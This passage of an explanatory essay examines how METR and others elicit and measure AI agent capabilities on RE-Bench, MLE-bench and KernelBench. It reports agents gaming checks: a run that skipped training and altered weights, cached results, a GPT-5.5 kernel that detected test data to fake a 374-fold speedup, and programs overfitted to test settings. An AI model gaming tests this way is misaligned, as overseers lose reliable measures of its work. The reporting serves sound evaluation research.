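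The method itself can also overstate gains. For chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, Davidson and colleagues first estimated a gain of about 9 on some maths tests, using Google's PaLM models. Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, so extra training compute looked less useful than it was and the prompt looked better by comparison. When they repeated the estimate with other models on eight mostly less mathematical datasets, the gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of them. On the eighth it was 0.05, a meaningless figure because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that a technique works well, or only that more training doesn't help much on that test.

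Davidson and colleagues recognised that the gain may also change with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single multiplier with one that varies with training compute. That paper and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) both compare ways of training models, and the latter explicitly leaves out techniques applied when using a model.

For METR's purposes, scaffolds pose the greatest difficulty. A model without a scaffold could not search a computer for a password, however much extra training it had, so there is no C′ to estimate. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agent scaffolds and suggested comparing one agent with another instead.

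They could give a figure for a programming test that doesn't require a scaffold. GPT-3.5, in an agent that explored many possible programs, beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. They put the gain above 10, at about 80 times the computing per problem, but had to rely on outside estimates of the computing OpenAI used to train each model. METR's horizon avoids the problem because it compares agents with other agents.

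Davidson and colleagues argued, much as METR did, that developers should treat measured capabilities as a lower bound and take precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level. Their example was Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a warning threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. This builds the safety margin into the pass mark, so everyone can see it in advance. METR instead scored average success and put the margin into a separate adjustment, which can be larger for an open release than for internal use but is also easier to argue down.

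Neither method specifies how much a developer should allow for several successive improvements. Davidson and colleagues suspected that techniques aimed at the same task have diminishing returns, so that two fivefold gains would together give less than a 25-fold gain, but they had too little data to check.

An estimate of the overall rate of improvement would get around this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that techniques of this kind add a further threefold efficiency improvement each year. At that rate, six months of progress would be equivalent to about 1.7 times the training compute. To turn this into an adjustment for n = 6, METR would still have to know how much its horizon rises when training compute is multiplied by 1.7, a relationship it said researchers had yet to measure.

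## Late 2024: research engineering tasks and repeated attempts

In its March 2024 protocol, METR wrote that it had not generally seen agents make good use of much more computing. By the end of that year, it had found an easy way to get them to do so on one type of task. METR ran an agent sixteen times for half an hour each and kept the best result, instead of running it once for eight hours. With the same model and the same total time on the AI chips, the score was much higher.

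### Seven problems with a number to improve

The tasks belong to RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), which METR published in November 2024. Its seven machine-learning engineering problems resemble some of the hardest parts of building frontier models. In each, the agent starts with a working program and has to improve some measurement of it, such as its running time.

In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Beth Barnes of METR gives two examples of research engineering tasks. One is to make a program more efficient by writing a custom kernel, a low-level program for AI chips. The other is to build a language model that fills in missing words without using division or exponentiation. Such models normally use both operations, and METR often added a twist like this so that an agent couldn't do well by reproducing a standard tutorial from memory.

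The problems measure different things, so METR puts their results on a common scale. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the two fixed points. The starting program scores 0. A reference solution, on which an expert spent much longer than eight hours, scores 1. If the scale between them is linear, the formula is:

normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

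Suppose the starting program takes 200 seconds to run and the reference solution takes 100. An agent that cuts the time to 125 seconds scores (125 − 200) / (100 − 200) = 0.75. An agent that beats the reference solution scores more than 1, and one that doesn't improve the program scores 0.

METR had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. It recruited them from its staff's professional networks, applicants for research jobs at METR and graduate students, and matched them to problems in their own areas. They worked in nearly the same environment as the agents and could use language models. Their average score after eight hours was 0.64.

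AI companies have since run the RE-Bench tasks themselves. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the agent's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% as high as the best expert-written ones. These best results don't show how the agent usually performs. Amazon still used RE-Bench to test its own model in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026).

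### One long run or sixteen short ones

Barnes showed her audience two graphs of METR's preliminary results. She introduced the first as the one she would use to scare people as little as possible. It compared some of the better human experts with the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. The experts took a while to get started, but they reached much higher scores and seemed likely to keep improving. The agent's scores levelled off, and more time and computing did not raise them.

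The second graph shows results for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024 under the same name as the earlier one. METR also split the agent's eight hours of chip time into separate half-hour attempts and took the best result, instead of using a single continuous run as in the first graph.

Barnes said that splitting the time made the biggest difference. It helped the newer Claude more than the older one, and without it their results were similar. An evaluator using only long runs would therefore have concluded that Anthropic made little progress on these tasks between June and October.

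Barnes attributed the levelling off to language models eventually repeating themselves or losing track of the task. Starting again clears the agent's earlier mistakes from its prompt, which should also help with loops like those in the 2023 pilot study. Someone in the audience asked why OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gained so little from larger budgets. Barnes guessed that o1 tried to do most things in one step and was not very good at running an experiment and then changing its plan.

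Restarting can't raise a score above the best that a single run can reach, though. Suppose a half-hour run scores 0.5 one time in four and 0 otherwise. One run scores 0.125 on average, the best of four about 0.34 and the best of sixteen about 0.495. Further runs add almost nothing because the maximum is 0.5. Similarly, repeated half-hour attempts won't solve a problem that needs five hours of connected work.

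METR's agents had not reached such a limit. Barnes also showed a graph that went beyond the fixed amount of chip time by adding more half-hour attempts. She described the result as a straight line that "just keeps going up". How strong this result is depends on the graph's time axis. If each step along the axis doubles the hours, each further gain of the same size takes twice as many added hours as the last.

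In the February 2025 report, DeepSeek-V3's score also rose with its time budget, and the model did roughly as well with 16 hours as o1 did with one. METR expected meaningfully higher scores from larger total budgets.

The gain from splitting eight hours into half-hour runs belongs on the engineering curve, and the change took very little work for how much it helped. Scores kept rising as METR added more runs, and that further gain belongs on the spending curve.

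### What the human curve measures

When both had eight hours per task, DeepSeek-V3 performed at the 24th percentile of experts. It did about as well as Anthropic's older Claude 3 Opus and much worse than o1 and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's report is inconsistent about whether DeepSeek-V3 scored just above or just below OpenAI's GPT-4o, presumably because their scores were close.

The same number of hours means different things for the agent and for the experts:

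| Total time | DeepSeek-V3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Best of 4 half-hour runs | Score two hours into one attempt |
| 8 hours | Best of 16 half-hour runs | Score at the end of one attempt |
| 16 hours | Best of 32 half-hour runs | Best of two experts' 8-hour attempts |

At eight hours, the expert has had one continuous attempt, while the agent has had sixteen chances to get a good result by luck. The comparison may still be fair, because an agent can start again with an empty prompt in seconds, and its users will do the same if that is the best way to use it. But an agent that matches the experts at eight hours hasn't shown that it can do eight hours of connected work.

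METR simulated the human curve above eight hours, using the better of two experts' results for 16 hours of work and the best of four for 32 hours. One person with 16 hours would spend the second eight building on the first, which two people working separately can't do. But taking the better result also raises the curve when one expert is stronger than the other. METR warned that the method might not show how well people would do with more time. If experts would have kept improving, as Barnes expected, the simulated curve is probably too low at the longest budgets, making the agents look better by comparison than they should.

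The comparison at two hours has a similar problem. METR asked its experts for a good score within two hours and the best possible score at eight. It recognised that someone pursuing both goals might do worse at each than someone pursuing only one. An expert who skipped early gains to set up a better long-term approach would score low at two hours, when an agent restarting every half hour is at its strongest.

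### The best scaffold depended on the model

METR varied the scaffold by model on RE-Bench. It ran DeepSeek-V3 in AIDE, an open-source scaffold that another group had built for data-science competitions, and the Claude models in a version of the Flock scaffold. For o1 it used attempts of two hours instead of half an hour, so an eight-hour budget allowed four attempts.

AIDE is a scaffold that searches through possible programs. According to *MLE-World* (2026), it first has the model draft a few complete solutions and runs them. If a program crashes, the model rewrites it using the error message. Otherwise the scaffold picks the best-scoring program so far and prompts the model to make a single change to it. At the end it submits the best-scoring program. METR's AIDE agents were therefore choosing the best of many programs within each half-hour run, before METR chose the best of the runs.

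METR did not choose AIDE for DeepSeek-V3 on its other tasks, which cover general software work and cyberattacks as well as AI research. It started with a basic scaffold called Modular, which worked well for most frontier models but badly for DeepSeek-V3. The agent often repeated the same failing action, and sometimes made up the output of commands that had produced none.

METR switched to a variant of Triframe, a more complicated scaffold. At each step, the model writes a plan and then six possible commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model rates every command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average rating. METR wrote that the switch significantly improved the model's performance, but gave no score for the old scaffold. AIDE beat Triframe in METR's first RE-Bench runs with DeepSeek-V3, so the best scaffold differed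 by task as well as by model.

A month before RE-Bench, OpenAI had published measurements of how much a scaffold can matter on similar tasks. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a data-science contest website. Each agent had 24 hours per competition, and its score was the share of competitions in which it did well enough for at least a bronze medal.

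| Model | Scaffold | Valid submissions | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% |
| o1-preview | AIDE | 82.8% | 16.9% |

Moving GPT-4o from OpenHands to AIDE doubled its score, about the same improvement as replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview inside AIDE. OpenHands produced almost as many valid submissions as AIDE, so the difference was mostly in their quality. Chan and colleagues found that agents in OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes after a few minutes, although the prompt told them to use the whole 24 hours. AIDE kept asking for improvements until time ran out or the model had produced 500 programs. MLAB also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled up the model's context window.

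Chan and colleagues had already fixed the most obvious faults in all three scaffolds, so these gaps remained after some elicitation. AIDE was built for Kaggle competitions, while the other two were general-purpose, so an agent may lose AIDE's advantage on a task without a score to improve. GPT-4o was the only model they ran in all three scaffolds, so their results don't show whether the order would change with another model.

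The number of graphics chips made little difference in the same study. GPT-4o in AIDE won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no graphics chip, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. These differences are within the margin of error. In the logs that Chan and colleagues read, the agent never tried to use the second chip.

### Who chooses the best attempt

More attempts made a large difference. Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview sixteen times on every competition and estimated how often at least one of k attempts would win a medal. If an agent wins c medals in n runs of a competition, the estimate for that competition is:

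pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those selections that contain no medal. If two of sixteen runs earn medals, for example, 3,003 of the 12,870 possible sets of eight contain no medal, and pass@8 is about 0.77. Averaged over all the competitions, o1-preview went from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o reached 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one.

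Here the hidden answer key is used to choose which attempt counts. Chan and colleagues also tested an agent that had to choose for itself. They gave GPT-4o one 100-hour run and let AIDE pick its best program by testing candidates on data it had set aside. The score rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. The comparison with the 17.0% from six separate attempts isn't exact, because those take up to 144 hours in total. Still, AIDE sometimes lost medals during the long run because it replaced a medal-winning program with one that only looked better on the data it had set aside.

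RE-Bench agents have a better check than this, because they can run one command that returns their current score and another that lists their earlier scores. When users can also score their own results, as they can with kernels, METR's best-of-k scores are a fair measure of what they could get.

Without a reliable way to check answers, most of the gain from repeated attempts can disappear. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small Llama model answered questions from a competition mathematics test. It produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the questions with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.44% with 10,000. But choosing the final answer by majority vote, or with another model that rated the answers, gave much lower scores. The largest improvement from any of these methods between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

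Voting can even lower accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy rose and fell as the number of votes grew, depending on the mix of easy and hard questions. If a model gives a particular wrong answer to a hard question more often than the right one, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win.

In much software work, tests check only part of what matters. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. It passed all the tests written by the projects' developers in 38% of its runs. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had poor documentation.

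An agent with sixteen attempts at these issues would probably pass the tests more often, but choosing an attempt because it passes the tests does not select for good documentation. Passing was still a sign of progress, since METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish the submissions that passed, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average for the reviewed issues. However, only four submissions passed, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR also thought that better scaffolds or prompts might close some of the gap. In a later study by METR (2026), project maintainers reviewed submissions that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified and said they would not have merged many of them.

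### When a failed attempt costs nothing

Keeping the best of sixteen attempts also assumes that the other fifteen do no harm. RE-Bench agents work in isolated environments that METR can reset, so a ruined run wastes only some computing time. Barnes said METR was still unsure whether best-of-k fairly represented agents' real-world abilities or was cheating, since most real tasks have no clear measure of success and are hard to restart.

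She thought the answer depended on the type of danger. An agent that steals money or spreads to new machines on its own, against human opposition, probably needs to be very reliable. If its first fraud attempt alerts the police, it can't go back and try a better version. The flat curve for a single long run is therefore the better guide for such an agent.

Speeding up AI research might be different, because people could arrange the work to suit the agent. A laboratory could give it separate experiments, score the results automatically and discard the bad ones, so the agent could help a lot even if it often failed. But if the laboratory put agents in charge of its whole research programme, one unnoticed mistake could spoil all the work that built on it.

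Barnes also expected the two curves to converge on tasks that are easy to score and restart. A developer can run a model many times, keep its best attempts and train it on them, so that it does as well in one attempt as it used to do in many. If she is right, today's best-of-k score on such a task is a rough forecast of a later model's ordinary score. This training method is harder to use on tasks without a clear score, so the forecast has less support there.

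### Reasons to adjust the scores down or up

METR left one of the seven RE-Bench tasks out of its DeepSeek-V3 evaluation because repeated attempts inflated the agents' scores on it. In this task, a small experiment on how a model's performance changes with its size, agents often did well by guessing good numbers. They wouldn't have thought to try other numbers on their own, but restarting them led to new guesses. If one guess in ten is good, sixteen attempts have an 81% chance of including a good one, even if the agent understands the task no better.

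Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the top-scoring run is a cheat. Barnes described a run in which the model decided training was unnecessary and just altered the weights slightly, which matched the reference model's performance very quickly. Other agents have stored results in advance to make their code look faster. If 5% of runs contain a cheat that gets a very high score, the best of sixteen will be a cheat 56% of the time, unless somebody reads the transcripts. METR briefly reviewed some of DeepSeek-V3's runs and found no cheating.

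METR also ignored runs that ended in a server error. The agent may have caused some of those errors, for instance by using up all the machine's memory, and leaving out those runs would raise its score. Every task had to be suitable for automatic scoring, which makes RE-Bench tidier than real research.

Other choices probably kept the scores down. METR had no development set for RE-Bench, and had found that improvements made on its general tasks didn't carry over well to AI research, so it did less elicitation on RE-Bench than on its other tasks. The time limit also includes time spent waiting for the model, so an agent gets fewer steps per run when the provider is slow.

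METR did only basic elicitation on DeepSeek-V3 and spent less time on it than on other models. It had the model write commands as plain text instead of using DeepSeek's own tool-calling system. METR's report gives conflicting guesses about what more elicitation would achieve. Near the start, METR speculates that much more elicitation, such as fine-tuning the model to act as an agent, would not significantly change the results. Later, it speculates that basic training of this kind could significantly increase the model's abilities as an agent. The second guess has more support in the report, because changing the scaffold alone had already made a significant difference on the general tasks.

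METR also ran DeepSeek-V3 only five times on each of six tasks. Taking the best of sixteen requires at least sixteen short runs, so each of the five was presumably a full set. Even so, a few lucky sets could move an average over six tasks, so small differences between models, such as the one between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, don't mean much.

An audience member asked Barnes how METR could be confident that weak elicitation wasn't the only reason a model fell below a danger threshold. "Basically we can't," she said. Her priority was to fix the obvious faults that appear in transcripts, such as a model submitting its work far too early, because these can make a score meaningless. She accepted that a skilled team with plenty of time, or someone with one very good idea, could still get much more out of a model. To allow for this, she suggested measuring how much elicitation had helped earlier models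 and leaving about that much room below the threshold.

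## February 2025: four engineer-weeks on GPU kernels

In February 2025, METR published a measurement of the kind Barnes had suggested. Earlier tests by other researchers had implied that a group of models could make programs for AI chips about 1.05 times as fast on average. METR spent about four engineer-weeks on the project, ran some of the same models with a better scaffold and many more attempts, and found that they made the programs 1.81 times as fast on average.

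### Kernels and KernelBench

Most large AI models run on chips called GPUs (graphics processing units). Kernels are low-level programs that run on a GPU, and each carries out part of a model's calculations, such as multiplying two matrices. Most researchers never write kernels themselves; they write their models in PyTorch, a Python library that calls a ready-made kernel for each operation.

This is convenient, but it can waste time. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices, adds a number to every entry of the result and then replaces negative entries with zero. With a separate kernel for each step, the GPU writes each intermediate result to its large, slow memory and then reads it back. A single kernel could do all three steps while the numbers are still in the chip's small, fast memory. Engineers call this fusion, and it takes specialist skill to do well because the best kernel depends on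 the chip and on the size and format of the data.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned this work into 250 tasks. In each, a model gets a working PyTorch program and must write a faster one that produces the same output. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete model architectures. Software compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs and times both.

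Their main measure is the share of tasks on which the new program is both correct and faster than the original. With one attempt per task, GPT-4o managed this on 4% of Level 1, 5% of Level 2 and none of Level 3. OpenAI's o1 did better, with 10%, 24% and 12%. Many of the other programs crashed or gave wrong answers. A few programs were impressive. For example, one model wrote a kernel for multiplying a matrix by a diagonal one (which is zero everywhere off the diagonal) that skipped the zeros and ran 13 times as fast as the original.

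### The tasks METR removed and added

METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks because their tests could not reliably distinguish good programs from bad ones. In one type of task, the program has to compute the average of a softmax, an operation that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. The average is always 1/n, so a program can return the right answer without using the input numbers.

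METR also removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. The test accepted any output within 0.01 of the correct one, so a program that returned only zeros would have passed. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), Agarwal, Garg and Singhal found that all zeros still passed KernelBench's check on 4 of 60 Level 1 problems.

KernelBench's developers later repaired many of the tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that METR removed 43 tasks. It keeps some of the operations METR had objected to, since they occur in real models.

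METR then added 14 harder tasks, called Level 5, from recent systems such as DeepSeek-V3, Llama and the video generator Hunyuan. It left out the existing Level 4, which the original study had not scored either. The resulting set had 219 tasks, all running on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

### The average speedup

The speedup on a task is the original program's running time divided by the running time of the agent's best correct program. If the agent never beats the original, METR counts the speedup as 1. The average speedup is the geometric mean over n tasks:

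average speedup = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

Here is how it works with three invented tasks:

| Task | Original time | Agent's best time | Old time / new time | Speedup counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 ms | 5 ms | 2 | 2 |
| B | 8 ms | 2 ms | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 ms | 9 ms | 0.67 | 1 |

The average speedup is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 1, which is 2. Without the floor at 1, task C would lower it to about 1.75.

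The floor makes sense for a user, who can discard a slower program and keep the old one. It also means that timing errors can only raise the average, because a program that looks faster by chance counts in the agent's favour while one that looks slower doesn't count against it. For this reason, when METR reports how many problems an agent sped up, it counts only speedups above 2%.

The geometric mean keeps a few huge speedups from dominating. If the agent also made a fourth task 30 times as fast, the ordinary average would rise to 9.25 but the geometric mean only to about 3.9.

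### An agent that builds on earlier attempts

METR's agent, KernelAgent, starts eight attempts at a task in parallel. Whenever one finishes, the scaffold samples a program from the finished attempts and the original code, taking their speedups into account, and starts a new attempt from it. The agent makes 300 attempts per task, or 40 with o1, which cost eight times as much to run. The scaffold checks every program's output against the original's.

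The model can write in PyTorch, CUDA (Nvidia's language for GPU programs) or Triton, which is easier to use than CUDA. METR supplied documentation for CUDA and Triton. It published the filtered tasks and the best programs but withheld the agent's source code because it didn't want to help the technique spread. Outsiders therefore can't easily check which parts of the agent mattered.

The best-of-k formula assumes independent attempts, like the separate runs on RE-Bench. It doesn't apply here because the fiftieth attempt, for example, can start from the best of the previous 49. That attempt may produce a kernel that the model would almost never write on a first try.

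One of the published programs, from o1, finds the position of the smallest number in each column of a set of tables. A simple kernel would give each of the 4,096 columns to its own block of threads, which run in parallel on a GPU. The o1 program gives eight columns to each block, so the GPU starts only 512 blocks, and the program runs 2.19 times as fast as the original.

A search this long also finds programs that score well because of faults in the test. METR discarded one program that was far too fast, probably because it had done no work and been given memory that still contained the original program's correct answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same weakness in KernelBench, which runs the original program just before the new one. METR also removed 17 programs that used CUDA streams, because it could not time them properly.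 Across 219 tasks, one undetected false 1,000-fold speedup would raise the average by about 3%.

### From 1.05 to 1.81

METR measured an average speedup of 1.81 when it took the fastest program for each task from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It calculated an average of 1.05 from the original results on its own version of the tasks.

The lower figure takes the best result from all seven models that Ouyang and colleagues had tested, including those three. The three alone could not have scored higher, so their gain was at least as large as the gap between the two figures.

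METR calls the new result "15 times higher", which is easy to misread because it compares only the part of each speedup above 1. Those parts are 0.81 and 0.05, a ratio of about 16 with these rounded numbers. The full speedups, 1.81 and 1.05, differ by a factor of about 1.7. A program that used to take 100 seconds would take about 95 at the original speedup and 55 at METR's, so the time saved is about nine times as large.

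The improvement was also broad. With all its models combined, METR got a speedup of more than 5% on 93% of problems. About 5% of problems had a 6.5-fold speedup, and the largest speedup was 30-fold. The average for all models was 2.01-fold, and it would still have been about 1.8-fold if the problems with a 6.5-fold speedup had shown no improvement.

### What caused the gain

METR attributes the gain mainly to its scaffold and to tuning the prompts. That may be right, but several other things changed at the same time:

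| | Original results | METR's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 1 per model | 300 per model, 40 for o1 |
| Spending per task | Under $1 | Up to $35 |
| Starting point of each attempt | Original program | Original program or an earlier attempt |
| Help in the prompt | One simple example | Tuned prompt, with Triton and CUDA documentation |

Together, the three models had up to 640 attempts at each task, compared with seven in the original results. METR did not report results for its scaffold with a single attempt or for the original prompt with 300. Without those results, it is impossible to tell how much each cause contributed to the gain.

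The choice of tasks probably explains little of the difference between the two figures, because both come from METR's version of the benchmark. Level 5 is a slight exception, because nobody had run the older setup on its 14 tasks and METR had to imitate the original prompting.

The KernelBench paper, which came out four days after METR's post, has some evidence on the other causes. Ouyang and colleagues gave models ten calls per task, either for ten separate attempts or for ten rounds of revising one program. When revising, the models in this table saw their previous program, any error messages and a breakdown of the program's running time. The figures are the share of tasks on which the model produced a correct program that ran faster than PyTorch.

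| Model and method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, one attempt | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, ten separate attempts | 11% | 14% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3, ten rounds of revision | 19% | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one attempt | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ten rounds of revision | 43% | 72% | 18% |

More attempts clearly help even without a better scaffold. With 100 separate attempts, DeepSeek-V3 reached 37% on Level 2, about the same as the stronger R1 with one. Revising earlier attempts helped R1 a lot on every level but was less reliable for V3, which did better on Level 2 when it started afresh each time. So part of METR's gain almost certainly came from the number of attempts, and how much the scaffold added probably depended on the model.

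DeepSeek-V3 never produced a correct program for 34 Level 1 tasks involving convolutions, a common operation in image models, even with 100 attempts at each.

A more helpful prompt can also lower a score. When Ouyang and colleagues added three examples of advanced kernel techniques, the models wrote more ambitious programs that crashed more often, and they produced a correct, faster program on fewer tasks. But o1 began to use one of the techniques on 77% of the matrix multiplication tasks, and those programs were faster than its earlier ones, though still slower than PyTorch.

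If the model has one attempt per task, it fails the task when it tries an ambitious program that doesn't work. With 300 attempts and a floor at 1, that failure costs only a few cents. So the same prompt could lower scores in the original setup and raise them in METR's. In that case, even an experiment that added one change at a time would give different estimates of the changes' effects depending on their order.

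### Still rising at 300 attempts

METR reports that performance rose with the number of attempts, following a smooth power law, and was still rising at 200 to 300 attempts. In a power law, each doubling of the attempts multiplies the speedup by the same factor.

If o3-mini, a newer OpenAI model that also reached 1.81, had got no speedup from its first attempt and then followed a hypothetical power law, its speedup after k attempts would be about k^0.104. Doubling the attempts to 600 would raise the speedup from 1.81 to about 1.95, and 3,000 attempts would give about 2.3.

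In a footnote explaining the curve, METR writes that the logarithm of the speedup rises roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Taken literally, this means the speedup grows exponentially, reaching about 3.3 at 600 attempts. METR probably meant the logarithm of the number of attempts, since that would match the power law in its main text.

Either way, this curve plots scores against spending. The study has only one data point for scores against engineering time, because METR published no scores from partway through the four engineer-weeks. Those weeks also included filtering the old tasks and writing new ones.

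METR estimates that optimising a task with o3-mini pays for itself if the program would otherwise run for at least 27 hours on an H100. A 1.81x speedup would save about 12 of those hours, so the optimisation costs roughly as much as renting the chip for half a day. Human kernel engineers often charge thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring one makes sense only for programs that run much longer.

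### A newer model and a fine-tuned older one

In METR's agent, o3-mini alone matched the combined result of the three older models, with fewer than half as many attempts. It also gave by far the best performance per dollar. METR notes that the older models had come out only about three months earlier. o3-mini has no score in the original setup, so we can't tell how much the agent helped it. But if a developer had set a safety margin using the older models, a single cheap model would have used up all of it within months.

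To test further elicitation, METR also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions to tasks in Levels 1 to 3, then tested it on Level 5. The fine-tuning closed almost all of the gap to o3-mini. The training and test tasks came from different levels, so the model could not simply have memorised the answers.

This is a striking result for a modest amount of training, but it rests on at most 14 tasks, and METR warns about the small sample. Scores on the DeepSeek tasks stayed much lower than on the rest of Level 5. The training solutions came from all of METR's agents, including those built on stronger models, so the test shows what GPT-4o could learn from better kernel writers. That is less worrying for someone assessing GPT-4o before any better model exists.

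### How much effort a test deserves

METR concluded that the original results "only elicited a small fraction of models' capabilities". By METR's measure, the original speedup in excess of 1 was about 6% of the excess the agent later reached. METR expected its own results to be too low as well, because it had spent only four engineer-weeks and $35 per task, far less than faster kernels are worth.

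METR therefore argues that the effort evaluators put into elicitation should be "commensurate to the economic value that models can actually provide". It estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide, and suggests in a footnote that the figure could easily be tens of billions. With savings that large, companies will spend far more than a dollar per task to get a good kernel, so a test that stops at a dollar will underestimate what the model does in serious use.

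The argument strengthens METR's March 2024 rule that evaluators should keep going while another team could rapidly and predictably do better, because it gives a reason to expect that another team will try. It works less well for abilities that are dangerous but have no market, such as helping with a terrorist attack. A task's value also doesn't guarantee that more effort will raise scores, so someone still has to test whether it does.

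METR's effort was small compared with a frontier company's. METR guessed that such companies spend about five engineer-years optimising each model architecture, or about 100,000 times the resources its agents used. Its study is therefore weak evidence of what a frontier company could get from the same models.

### What the speedups leave out

METR avoided claiming that agents could do a kernel engineer's job. The starting programs were naive PyTorch code, the kind a small research group might write, rather than kernels that experts had optimised. Each task used one chip and fixed data sizes, and covered running a model but not training it. No human experts attempted the same tasks, so it is unclear how impressive a 1.81x speedup is.

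The agents' best programs were also less original than the best human ones. The agents failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2, a well-known kernel written by human experts, to new constraints. METR thought a similar agent was unlikely ever to write kernels that sophisticated, partly because the models could produce only a limited amount of text.

Some of the tasks were too short to measure well. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab later found dozens that finished in microseconds on an H100. On tasks that short, starting a kernel can take longer than running it. The lab enlarged one such task so that its running time rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Because METR's study came before this fix, some of its speedups may come from starting fewer kernels, which helps much less on larger inputs.

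### Stronger baselines

A speedup also depends on how fast the original program is. Recent Nvidia chips have special circuits that multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. PyTorch can use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers, but only if the user turns on a setting that KernelBench leaves off. A model can therefore get a large speedup just by using circuits that the user could have turned on with one line of code.

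In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) switched the setting on for the original programs and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. They gave seven models five attempts at each task. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its programs were slower than PyTorch on average. On Level 2, the new baseline alone cut its average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it to 0.85.

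The hidden tests caught some plain cheating. One task was to replace negative numbers with zero, but the standard test used only positive numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the size of the test data and returned matching inputs unchanged, for an apparent 374-fold speedup.

METR's figures may contain some of the same inflation, since METR also measured against plain PyTorch programs and its tolerance of 0.01 allows lower precision. But the 0.88 and the 1.81 aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues set no floor at 1, so slower programs pull their average down. Under METR's rule, GPT-5.5's average would have been above 1, because it beat PyTorch on 53% of problems. On Level 2 with 16-bit numbers, where PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, it reached 1.63. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models no feedback and few attempts, and they expect that revision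 would improve the results.

Results also vary from chip to chip, and METR measured its speedups only on the H100. *KernelBenchX* (2026) reports that 46.6% of correct kernels were slower than PyTorch and that the median speedup was almost exactly 1. The share of slower kernels ranged from 18% on one type of Nvidia chip to 76% on another.

### Kernels that fit the test too closely

As on RE-Bench, more attempts also mean more chances to find a program that does well only on the test, which can inflate both the speedups and the elicitation gain.

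In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied a search similar to METR's, in which a model repeatedly revises the best program so far. The programs ran on Apple chips, and the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. After each search, Gallego tested the winning program in a new setting, such as with a different data size. Of 53 programs that had beaten the original by at least 5%, 16 lost that advantage in the new setting.

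In nine of the 16, the model had tuned the program to the measured settings and left the code for other cases slow. One Claude program was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured settings and 0.90 times as fast on the new one. Two others gave wrong answers. Two of the 16 were harmless, because the original program was already close to the chip's limit on the new setting.

Nobody had told the models to cheat, but the search kept whatever scored best, and the score didn't penalise neglecting the other cases. In Gallego's mathematical model of such a search, the possible inflation of the score is proportional to √(k/N), where k is the number of comparisons and N is the number of test cases. Making four times as many comparisons on the same cases can therefore double the inflation.

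The o1 program described earlier makes a similar assumption. According to a comment in its code, it is written for tables of exactly 256 rows. This isn't cheating, because a user whose tables always have 256 rows gets the full benefit, and Zhang and colleagues treat this kind of specialisation as normal engineering. METR lists its fixed data sizes as a limitation because data sizes are fixed in only some real uses.

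METR did not test its programs on new data sizes, so nobody knows how much of the rise from 1.05 to 1.81 would remain on them. Gallego's results don't justify subtracting 30% from METR's gain, because Gallego's tasks, chips and models were all different, and 37 of the 53 winning programs kept their advantage.

### From single kernels to whole models

Even a genuine speedup on one kernel may do little for the model that uses it. If a kernel accounts for a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program's speedup is:

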